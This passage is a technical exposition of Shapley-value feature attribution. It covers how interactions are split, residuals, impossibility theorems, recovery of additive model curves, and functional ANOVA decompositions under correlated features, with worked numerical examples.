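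The same thing happens in trained models. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree on sensor data to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the predicted probability was 0.24 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only the light level known, 0.25 with only the hour known, and 0.01 with both known. The light level's Shapley value is its main effect of 0.16 plus half of the −0.40 interaction, or −0.04. Someone who saw only this value would probably dismiss the light level as unimportant, although adding it to the hour lowers the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01.

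### Pure, partial and full effects

An explanation doesn't have to share interactions out at all. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three ways of treating the interactions that involve a feature $i$:

- The pure effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, ignores them and counts only the main effect.
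- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which counts an equal share of each.
- The full effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, counts each of them whole, because removing a feature from the complete set deletes every component that contains it.

For the applicant's income these are 10, 20 and 30 points.

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so each term is one component. The table shows how much of each term counts toward the first feature.

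| Effect | $x_1$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ | Value at $(1, 1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 11/6 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At $(1, 1, 1)$ the prediction is 5 and the baseline is 0. The pure effects of the three features add up to 3 because they omit both interactions. The full effects add up to 8 because they include the pair component twice and the triple component three times. Only the partial effects add up to 5. They also take the most computation, since exact Shapley values generally require evaluating $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, while a pure or full effect takes two evaluations.

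Many familiar methods fit into this scheme, whether they explain a prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's error.

| What the method explains | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Partial dependence at the person's own value, minus the baseline | SHAP | Occlusion |
| Variance of the predictions | Lower Sobol' index | Owen's Shapley value | Upper Sobol' index |
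| Prediction error | Error of a model trained on one feature | SAGE | Permutation importance |

Occlusion replaces one feature with a reference value and measures how the prediction changes. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data set and measures how much worse the model predicts. SAGE divides the model's predictive performance among the features by their Shapley values.

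Comparing a feature's pure, partial and full effects can reveal interactions that no single effect would show. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained to rate film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It slightly lowered the score by itself, but interacted strongly and positively with "bad" and "enjoyable", as one might expect, since it turns the complaint into a concession.

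The framework of Gevaert and Saeys allows more varied attribution methods, each defined by three choices: which behavior of the model to explain, how to decompose the model, and which coefficients to combine the values $v(S)$ with. The coefficients can be those of a pure, partial or full effect, but there are many others. The Banzhaf value, for example, comes from the study of voting power and averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features with equal weight. A component of $S$ adds to that contribution only when the other $|S| - 1$ members are already present, which happens in a fraction $1/2^{|S|-1}$ of those sets. So each feature gets half of a pair component, as with the Shapley value, but only a quarter of a triple component. In the example at $(1, 1, 1)$, the Banzhaf values add up to 4.75 instead of 5.

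Fumagalli and colleagues' scheme is easier to use for choosing a method, since the user decides directly how much interactions should count. Gevaert and Saeys's scheme is better suited to proving general results about methods, and it also covers rules that divide interactions unequally.

### The case for an equal split

The simplest way to divide an interaction unequally is to always reveal the features in the same order. If payment history comes first, it gets 20 points and income gets 30, so income receives the entire interaction. The total is still 50. Gevaert and Saeys show that averaging over orders with any fixed probabilities preserves efficiency. They also cite a 1988 result by Robert Weber that no other weighted average of a feature's contributions does so for every game. The Shapley value is the only one of these averages that also treats interchangeable features alike.

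The best defence of the equal split is that nothing in $v$ distinguishes one member of the group from another in a single-term game, so any reason for favoring income over payment history would have to come from outside $v$. Causal knowledge sometimes provides such a reason. Christopher Frye and colleagues developed asymmetric Shapley values for cases where it suggests that some features should come before others.

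Symmetry alone does not justify splitting the interaction equally, because income and payment history have different main effects and so are not interchangeable in the applicant's value function as a whole. Dividing the interaction in proportion to the main effects, 10 to 20, would give income about 16.7 points in total and payment history about 33.3. This rule also treats interchangeable features alike, and its attributions add up to 50. Linearity excludes it by requiring the interaction to be divided as if the main effects did not exist. I think that requirement is more a reasonable convention than a demand of fairness, and it leaves open whether the interaction should be divided at all.

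### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley values and adding a measure of what they leave out. Each set of known features can be drawn as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one feature. Each edge has a value, which is the change in $v$ from adding that feature. If the features do not interact, all the edges that add income have the same value.

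To find the residual of income, we keep the changes on the edges that add income and set those on all other edges to zero. We then find the value function $v_{\text{income}}$ whose own changes are the best least-squares match to these numbers. With every feature known, $v_{\text{income}}$ equals the Shapley value of income, a result that Kumar and colleagues take from Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst. The residual is the list of differences, one for each edge, between these numbers and the changes in $v_{\text{income}}$.

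For the applicant, the best match is 0 with nothing known, 15 with income, −5 with payment history and 20 with both.

| Edge | Target | Best match | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing → income | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Payment history → both | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Nothing → payment history | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Income → both | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The length of this residual, the square root of the sum of squares, is 10. With two features, the length is always half the size of the interaction, so it is zero for the additive score with the same Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues prove that the residuals of all features are zero exactly when the value function is additive.

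Residuals can also be computed for groups of features. At $(1, 1, 1)$, with independent features that average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. In the second model, features 2 and 3 each have a nonzero residual, while feature 1 and the group $\{2, 3\}$ have residuals of zero, so features 2 and 3 interact only with each other.

However, the length of a residual doesn't give the sign of an interaction. Interactions of 20 and −20 points both produce a length of 10. The exact calculation also needs $v$ for every set of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Anyone who has all those values could compute the components directly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about their models.

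### The impossibility theorems

Some failures of Shapley values are unrelated to interactions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers the use of Shapley values to predict what would happen if a feature changed. It cites a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

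Their theorems cover any method that satisfies efficiency and, when the model is a sum of one-feature curves, gives each feature the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the input of interest.

If a credit score depends only on income and an applicant scores 600, the Shapley value of income is 600 minus the average score. Changing the scores at incomes far from the applicant's can make that average 550, 600 or 650, so the Shapley value can be 50, 0 or −50 while the scores at nearby incomes stay the same. The score could also rise, fall or stay flat as income increases near the applicant's, and a suitable change elsewhere would keep the Shapley value at 50.

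Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that, for any behavior near the input and any number, some model behaves that way and has that number as the feature's Shapley value. They assume that the background data include values outside this neighborhood of the input and that the class of possible models contains the necessary piecewise linear functions, as it does for reasonably large neural networks.

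A feature's attribution alone is not enough to tell reliably whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. For any rule that guesses the direction from the attribution, the worst success rate among models where the prediction rises and the worst among models where it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to the feature at all.

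This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images, and compared the guesses with how the networks responded to a slight change in one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as its gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

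These theorems do not depend on the equal split. Their proof uses sums of one-feature curves, which have no interactions to divide, so listing every component of the prediction would not help. In the credit example, the list would contain only the same number, 50. Plotting the whole income curve would answer the question, as would running the model on slightly different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests and calculate how many evaluations are enough in one case. With about 20,000 evaluations, a test of whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark would detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

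## When Shapley values recover the components of an additive model

If a credit score is a sum of one curve per feature, a lender can recover the income curve by plotting the interventional Shapley value of income against income for many applicants. The plotted points follow the curve exactly, apart from a shift up or down. Bordt and von Luxburg proved this as part of a theorem that also covers models with interactions.

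### Models without interactions

Suppose the model is an ordinary GAM, $f(x) = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. Its interventional Shapley values are then

$$\phi_i(x) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

If an applicant's income adds 70 points to the score and past applicants' incomes added 50 on average, the Shapley value of income is 20. This value is the same for everyone with that income, whatever their payment history.

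The proof takes two steps. Under the interventional rule, each known feature contributes the height of its curve at the applicant's value, and each unknown feature contributes the average height of its curve:

$$v_x(S) = g_0 + \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

Revealing feature $i$ therefore changes $v$ by $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, regardless of which features are already known. That difference is the main effect of feature $i$, and every component of two or more features is zero. Since there are no interactions to split equally among the features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ equals its main effect.

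This argument holds however the features depend on each other, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For additive models, at least, it also resolves the common objection that the interventional rule may score impossible combinations of features, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of payment history. That score is just the sum of two curve heights, and each height belongs to some real applicant.

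The shift is unavoidable because adding 5 points to the income curve and subtracting 5 from the payment history curve gives the same model. Lundberg and Lee had already derived the formula for linear models with independent features, where it becomes $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ for a coefficient $w_i$. The software package SHAP includes a routine for additive models that, according to its documentation, gives wrong answers for models with interactions.

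If the features are independent, the observational value function equals the interventional one, so the theorem holds for it too.

The result is also useful for models that are additive in only some features. If $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + h(x_2, \dots, x_d)$, no interaction component contains the first feature, so its interventional Shapley values still trace $g_1$ however complicated $h$ is. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) gives a short proof for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The proof covers models in which every tree that splits on the feature splits on nothing else. Each such tree is a function of that feature alone, and the other trees give it zero credit.

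Mayer illustrated this with 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims, using ten features to predict the final cost of a claim. He trained one model with no interactions and another in which only the accident date and the worker's sex were additive. In the second model, the Shapley values of those two features were exactly parallel to their partial dependence plots, while the Shapley values of the interacting features were scattered.

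Additivity depends on the scale of the prediction. Mayer's models are additive in the logarithm of the expected cost. In the first model, being female adds about 0.32 to this logarithm, which multiplies the expected cost by about 1.38. That is an extra $380 on a claim of $1,000 and $3,800 on a claim of $10,000. A Shapley value in dollars would therefore include interactions that a Shapley value on the log scale does not.

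### Models with interactions up to order n

For a GAM of order 2 or more, single-feature numbers are no longer enough, and the explanation must report groups as well. The general theorem concerns explanations that assign a number $I_S$ to every group $S$ of at most $n$ features, in the form

$$I_S = f_S + \text{a weighted sum of components } f_T \text{ with } T \supset S \text{ and } |T| > n$$

In words, the number for a group is its own component plus shares of components too large for the explanation to list. The Shapley value is the case $n = 1$. Bordt and von Luxburg show that their n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all have this form for every $n$. The three indices differ only in how they weight the larger components. If $f$ is a GAM of order $n$ and the value function is interventional, the larger components are all zero, so all three indices return $f_S$ exactly.

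The additive form rules out double counting, so an explanation that lists an interaction separately has to leave it out of the single-feature numbers. For the applicant with main effects of 10 and 20 points and an interaction of 20, the Shapley values are 20 and 30, which already include the interaction. Listing the 20-point interaction alongside them would bring the total to 70 instead of 50.

We still have to show that the component $f_S$ is zero when the group $S$ has more than $n$ features. We write $f$ as a sum of terms $g_T$, each with at most $n$ features. By linearity, we can treat each term separately. Since $S$ is larger than $T$, it has a member $i$ that $g_T does not use. In the alternating sum for $f_S$, each set $L$ without $i$ has the opposite sign to $L \cup \{i\}$. Under the interventional rule, learning feature $i$ doesn't change the average of $g_T$, so each such pair cancels.

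The same argument works for any group $S$, even a small one, whose features do not all appear in one term. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$, the interventional decomposition can have components for $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, but never for $\{1,2\}$, however correlated the features are. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* therefore calls this decomposition minimal.

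However, the recovered components need not be the terms the modeler wrote down. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean 1. The modeler wrote a single interaction term, but the interventional decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

For the input $(3, 2)$, the prediction of 6 consists of a baseline of 1, main effects of 2 and 1, and an interaction of 2. These main effects are correct, because someone who knows only that $x_1 = 3$ should predict 3 instead of the average of 1.

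Some facts about an interaction do not depend on the choice of decomposition. In a model of order 2, we can take the effect of raising two features together and subtract the effects of raising each alone. Raising both features from $(3, 2)$ by 1 gives $12 - 8 - 9 + 6 = 1$ for the modeler's term $x_1x_2$, and $6 - 3 - 4 + 2 = 1$ for the recovered interaction $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$. Main effects cancel in this calculation, so every decomposition of order 2 gives the same result.

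### Why observational values need independence

The pairing argument fails for the observational rule when features are dependent, because learning a feature that a term doesn't use can still change the term's expected value. For example, let the model be $f(x) = x_1$ and both features be standard normal with correlation 0.5, so that the expected value of $X_1$ given $X_2 = x_2$ is $0.5x_2$. The table gives both value functions at the input $(1, 1)$.

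| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Observational $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, as the theorem requires. Under the observational rule, feature 2 contributes 0.5 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. It therefore gets 0.25, even though the model never uses it, and feature 1 gets 0.75.

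In terms of components, the observational rule splits $x_1$ into

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = 0.5x_2, \qquad f_{12} = -0.5x_2$$

The main effect of feature 1 is correct, but feature 2 also gets a main effect, and the "interaction" only cancels it. Splitting that interaction equally gives $\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.25x_2$ and $\phi_2 = 0.25x_2$. Two people with $x_1 = 1$ receive the same prediction, but feature 1 gets 0.75 if $x_2 = 1$ and 1.25 if $x_2 = -1$.

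Bordt and von Luxburg's own counterexample is $x_1 + x_2$ with the same kind of features. With a correlation of 0.5, the observational Shapley value of the first feature is $1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ this equals 1, the correct value, so checking only that input would miss the problem. At $(1, -1)$ it is 1.5, although the correct value is still 1.

The unused feature can also get negative credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers $f(x) = x_1$ with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree with probability $p$. At $(1, 1)$ the observational Shapley value of the second feature is $(p - 1/2)/2$. This is 1/4 when the features always agree, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues, and −0.1 when they agree 30% of the time. It is zero only at $p = 1/2$, where the features are independent.

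This matters in disputes about discrimination, where people may want to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that when features are dependent, only the interventional rule guarantees an unused feature a value of zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which one side wants an explanation to credit a feature for the information it carries about other features. That aim is reasonable, but such credit cannot show that the model uses the feature.

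### A check with Kernel SHAP

People usually work with estimates of Shapley values, so Bordt and von Luxburg checked whether a common estimation method also recovers the curves. They used the Folktables Travel data, which come from the 2016 US census survey in California and cover 133,549 people. The task is to predict whether someone's commute takes longer than 20 minutes from ten personal characteristics. They trained a GAM without interactions and explained its raw score, which is additive, using Kernel SHAP with its default settings. Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating interventional Shapley values for any model.

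The model had learned a curve with steps for the feature that records the area where a person works. The Kernel SHAP values of people in the test set lay almost exactly on that curve.

The accuracy is less surprising given how Kernel SHAP works. It evaluates $v$ for a sample of feature sets and fits a linear formula in the on-off variables $z_i$ to the results by weighted least squares, with the total fixed in advance. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that if $v$ is linear in these variables, the correct coefficients fit every sampled set perfectly. The estimate is then exact once the sample contains enough different sets to determine the coefficients, so the Folktables check tests the software more than the theorem.

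The estimates are less reliable for partly additive models. When some features interact in complicated ways, no linear formula fits perfectly, and in a finite sample part of the error ends up in the coefficients of features not involved in those interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five features, where the first two interact at most with each other and the other three form a separate nonlinear term. With 100 random sets and their complements, Kernel SHAP estimated the first Shapley value as −0.8593; the exact value is −0.8153. They report that the same problem affects features with no interactions. A method that adds features in a random order and then in the reverse order got the first two values exactly right with one such pair of orders.

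### Shapley values do not approximate the model near the input

The recovery theorem's formula for the Shapley values of an additive model does not involve the slope of any curve. It is therefore wrong to say, as people often do, that Shapley values approximate a complicated model by a simple one near the input.

Take $f(x) = x_1^2$ with a standard normal feature. Its Shapley value is $x_1^2 - 1$.

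| $x_1$ | Slope of $f$ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |

At 1 and −1 the prediction is average, so the Shapley value is zero even though a small change in the feature would move the prediction. At 0 a small change has almost no effect, but the Shapley value is −1. The step-shaped curve in the Folktables model gives a similar result, since its slope is zero almost everywhere but the Kernel SHAP values follow the heights of the steps.

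The misunderstanding may come from the linear formula that Kernel SHAP fits. The formula is linear in binary variables that indicate whether each feature is known, so it approximates $v$ across sets of features. It doesn't describe how $f$ responds to small changes in feature values.

### What scatter in a Shapley plot means

Analysts often plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself, with one dot per person. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced these graphs as SHAP dependence plots. The dots form a curve for an additive feature, but for most features in real models they form a cloud because people with the same feature value have different Shapley values.

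Under the interventional rule, this vertical scatter can come only from interactions, because people with the same $x_i$ have the same main effect. In the earlier example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.3, the first feature's Shapley value is $x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$. The dots spread out at $x_1 = 1$ because people differ in $x_2$, but they are all at −0.3 when $x_1 = 0$. Little scatter at one value of $x_1$ therefore does not rule out an interaction at other values.

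Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, prove a general version for methods that describe a feature's effect on each person using only the components that contain the feature. At any fixed feature value, the variation between people then depends only on interactions. Their algorithm uses this to divide the population into groups with little variation. They tested it on an outcome that equals $3x_1 + x_3$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1 + x_3$ otherwise, with three independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neural network trained on 500 noisy examples had an almost flat partial dependence curve for $x_1$, which wrongly suggested that the feature had no effect. Using the individual curves averaged in that plot, the algorithm split the data once, near $x_3 = 0$, which removed almost all the variation.

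A Shapley plot of the noise-free function would have shown the interaction as two crossing lines with slopes 1.5 and −1.5. These are half the true slopes because $x_3$ receives the other half of the interaction.

The absence of scatter is harder to interpret. If the features are independent, the interaction components are uncorrelated with each other and with every function of $x_i$ alone, so their shares cannot cancel for everyone. A plot with no scatter across the whole population then means that the feature has no interactions. This conclusion can be wrong when the features are dependent. Suppose $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the two standardized features are always equal in the data. The first feature's interventional Shapley value is $(x_1x_2 - 1)/2$, which equals $(x_1^2 - 1)/2$ for everyone in the data, so the plot shows no scatter even though the model is a pure interaction.

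Under the observational rule, even scatter is weak evidence of an interaction. For $f(x) = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, the plot of $\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.25x_2$ against $x_1$ is scattered, while the plot of $\phi_2 = 0.25x_2$ against $x_2$ is a straight line. The usual interpretation would wrongly imply that the first feature interacts with another and that the second has an additive effect.

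Plots made with TreeSHAP, the standard fast algorithm for tree models, need similar care. Mayer and Wüthrich note that it usually relies on a version of the observational rule derived from the tree structure. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each one. For example, a single tree might predict $x_1 + x_2$ for two evenly split yes-or-no features that agree 80% of the time, splitting on $x_1$ first. For people with $x_2 = 1$, this version of TreeSHAP gives $x_2$ a value of 0.35 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0.65 if $x_1 = 0$, although the model is additive and the interventional value is 0.5 in both cases. Mayer's result for boosted trees avoids this problem because no tree in it combines the additive feature with another one.

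The same caution applies to the best-known example of such a plot. The 2018 paper that introduced these plots trained a model of mortality on 9,932 people from a US health survey and plotted the Shapley values of systolic blood pressure. The dots were scattered, and coloring them by age suggested that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. Such an interaction is medically plausible, but some of the scatter may instead reflect the correlation between blood pressure and age, because blood pressure tends to rise with age and the model's trees could combine the two. Recomputing the values with the interventional rule would separate the two explanations.

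## What changes when features are correlated

When features are correlated, the credit each one gets depends on the rule for removing features. Suppose a model multiplies two standard normal features, $f(x) = x_1x_2$, and a person has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the prediction is 2. Four common ways of splitting the model would all give each feature a Shapley value of 1 if the features were independent, but they give four different answers when the correlation is 0.5.

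### Four ways to split a product

The simplest rule replaces every unknown feature with its value in a fixed reference input $b$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Analysts often use each feature's average as the reference, which is 0 for both features here. When only one feature is known, the other is set to 0 and so the product is 0. The interaction therefore accounts for the whole prediction of 2, and each feature gets 1. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear model, this reference gives the same components as the interventional rule, however correlated the features are.

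Under the interventional rule, the value when neither feature is known is the average of $X_1X_2$, which equals the correlation, 0.5. Knowing only that $x_1 = 2$ gives $2 \times \mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$, and knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ also gives 0. Each main effect is therefore −0.5 and the interaction is 2.5. Each feature gets its main effect plus half the interaction, so its Shapley value is $-0.5 + 2.5/2 = 0.75$.

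The observational rule averages only over people who share the known values. People with $x_1 = 2$ have an average $x_2$ of 1, so their average prediction is 2. People with $x_2 = 1$ have an average $x_1$ of 0.5, so their average prediction is 0.5, the same as for the whole population. The first feature has a main effect of 1.5, the second has none, and the interaction is zero. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 and 0, although the model is symmetric in the two features.

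The generalized functional ANOVA starts from a condition on the components instead of a value function. Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own features:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X_S)\, g(X_T)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g$$

In the classical functional ANOVA for independent features, any two components are uncorrelated. When two features are correlated, their main effects may be correlated too, because neither main effect includes the other's feature. The interaction must still be uncorrelated with both main effects.

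### Working out the generalized case

For two features, the condition makes $f_\emptyset + f_1 + f_2$ the projection of $f$ onto the additive functions, which is the sum of one-feature curves closest to $f$ in average squared error. The interaction $f_{12}$ is the difference between $f$ and this sum.

To find the curves, we average $f$ over everyone with the same $x_1$. The interaction averages to zero in each such group, which leaves

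$$f_1(x_1) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_2(X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_1 = x_1\bigr] - 0.5$$

The right side is $0.5x_1^2 - 0.5$, or $0.5(x_1^2 - 1)$. Since the problem is symmetric, it makes sense to try $f_1 = c(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $f_2 = c(x_2^2 - 1)$. Given $x_1$, the second feature has mean $0.5x_1$ and variance 0.75, so $X_2^2 - 1$ averages $0.25(x_1^2 - 1)$. The equation becomes

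$$c + 0.25c = 0.5, \qquad c = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

At $(2, 1)$ the main effects are $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ and $0.4 \times 0 = 0$, and the interaction is $2 - 0.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$. Splitting the interaction equally between the two features gives Shapley values of 1.35 and 0.15.

| Decomposition | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1 |
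| Interventional | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Observational | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.35, 0.15 |

The Shapley values add up to 2 in the first row and to 1.5 in the other three, because those decompositions start from 0.5.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, solve the two-feature equations by alternating between them. In this example, starting with $f_2$ at zero gives $f_1$ a coefficient of 0.5. Substituting this $f_1$ into the other equation gives $f_2$ a coefficient of 0.375. The next round gives 0.406 for $f_1$ and 0.398 for $f_2$, and both coefficients converge to 0.4.

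The observational main effect uses the first coefficient, 0.5. The observational rule applies this coefficient to both features, so it counts the information they share twice. Its interaction term, $0.5 - (x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, cancels the excess.

Unlike the observational rule, the generalized functional ANOVA gives an unused feature no credit if the decomposition is unique. If $f$ depends on only some of the features, we can decompose it using those alone. The result also meets the condition for the full set of features, so by uniqueness it is the decomposition for the full set. The same argument applies to each term of an additive model, so the generalized Shapley values trace the model's curves exactly, as the interventional ones do.

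| Decomposition | Can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs | Can credit an unused feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input | Yes | No |
| Interventional | Yes | No |
| Observational | No | Yes |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | No | No, if the decomposition is unique |

The drawback is that the value function is hard to interpret. Every decomposition has a value function, which adds up the components whose features are all known. In the example, knowing only $x_1 = 2$ gives $0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7$. People with $x_1 = 2$ have an average prediction of 2, and setting $x_1 = 2$ for everyone in the population would give an average prediction of 0. Since 1.7 matches neither average, it is hard to interpret as a prediction for someone when we know only $x_1$.

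### When the decomposition exists and is unique

The statistician Charles Stone studied components of this kind in a 1994 paper on estimating functions with polynomial splines. Giles Hooker built on this work in 2007 to diagnose how functions with many inputs behave. Rahman (2014) recounts in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* that Hooker proved a unique decomposition exists for dependent features under a mild restriction on their distribution.

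Chastaing and her co-authors, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2012, weakened Stone's assumptions. They require a constant $M > 0$ such that, for every way of dividing the features into two groups,

$$p(x) \ge M\, p_S(x_S)\, p_{\bar S}(x_{\bar S})$$

where $p$ is the joint density and the other two factors are the densities of the groups. In words, no combination of values may be too much rarer than it would be if the groups were independent. Even a normal pair with correlation 0.5 fails this test, because the ratio of the two sides shrinks to zero for people with a very high value of one feature and a very low value of the other. For their examples, Chastaing and colleagues instead mixed an independent normal distribution with a correlated one.

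They also used the decomposition to divide the variance of the predictions among the components. Each component's share is its own variance plus its covariances with the other components, except those whose features are a subset or superset of its own. In the product example, each main effect gets 32% of the variance and the interaction gets 36%. The shares always add up to 100%, but some can be negative. For $2x_1 - x_2$ with standardized features and a correlation of 0.9, the first feature gets 157% and the second gets −57%.

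In one of their numerical examples, with the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, they make the easy mistake of taking the exact interaction to be $x_1x_2$ minus its average. When the features are correlated, the average of $x_1x_2$ among people with the same $x_1$ depends on $x_1$, so this term violates their own condition. It would account for 22% of the variance, while their alternating method estimated 17%. They attribute the gap to estimation error, but the true share must be below 22% because part of $x_1x_2$ belongs in the main effects.

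The product example with normal features is covered by a later theorem of Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, which a journal published in 2025. It has two conditions:

- Two groups of features may share only the information in the features they have in common. This rules out, for example, a data set in which birth year determines age.
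- A certain matrix of correlations between groups must be positive definite. For each pair of groups, its entry is minus the highest correlation between any function of one group and any function of the other, after removing what their common features explain.

With two features, the second condition only requires the highest correlation between a function of one feature and a function of the other to be below 1. When the features are jointly normal, no such functions correlate more strongly than the features themselves, so the highest correlation here is 0.5 and the decomposition is unique.

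Il Idrissi and colleagues call both conditions reasonable, but the second becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. For example, three normal features can all have pairwise correlations of 0.5. The part of the matrix for single features then has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Each row of this part adds up to zero, so the matrix is not positive definite. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this ordinary distribution, although a unique decomposition might still exist.

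The orthogonality condition is a choice. Once the lower-order components are in place, there are many ways to choose the space of functions that contains the next component, and requiring it to be uncorrelated with the lower-order functions is only one of them.

### Explicit solutions from 2026

An analyst may know that a decomposition exists without knowing how to compute it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (June 2026) calls computing it "a difficult and open problem" and says that no closed formulas exist for dependent inputs. But one research group had already published explicit solutions for two broad cases.

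In March, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, treated features that take a finite number of values. They build each component from functions that divide by the probability of a person's values. If feature $i$ has categories $0, \dots, N_i - 1$, the functions for a group $S$ are

$$\varphi_S^{(z)}(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in S}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{x_i = z_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_i = N_i - 1\}\bigr)}{p_S(x_S)}$$

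where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and each $z_i$ is any category except the last.

Dividing by the probability makes $\varphi_S^{(z)}$ orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of the features in $S$. The average of their product weights each combination of feature values by its probability, which cancels the denominator. Summing over a feature in $S$ that the other function does not use then gives one +1 and one −1, so the average is zero.

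The lender in the earlier example approves anyone with a high income or a flawless payment history. Half of all applicants have each advantage. If 80% of applicants have either both or neither, the probability is 0.4 for both, 0.4 for neither, and 0.1 for each advantage alone. The interaction is then a multiple of a function that equals $1/0.4 = 2.5$ for applicants with both or neither and $-1/0.1 = -10$ for those with exactly one.

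To find the multiple, we add the values for both and neither and subtract those for exactly one, which removes the constant and the main effects. This gives $1 + 0 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for the lender's decisions and $2.5 + 2.5 + 10 + 10 = 25$ for the function, so the multiple is $-1/25$.

| | Independent features | 80% have both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (approval rate) | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of each advantage, if present | 0.25 | 0.25 |
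| Interaction, both or neither | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Interaction, exactly one | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In this example, the dependence between the features leaves the main effects unchanged, but it shrinks the interaction for common kinds of applicants and enlarges it for rare ones.

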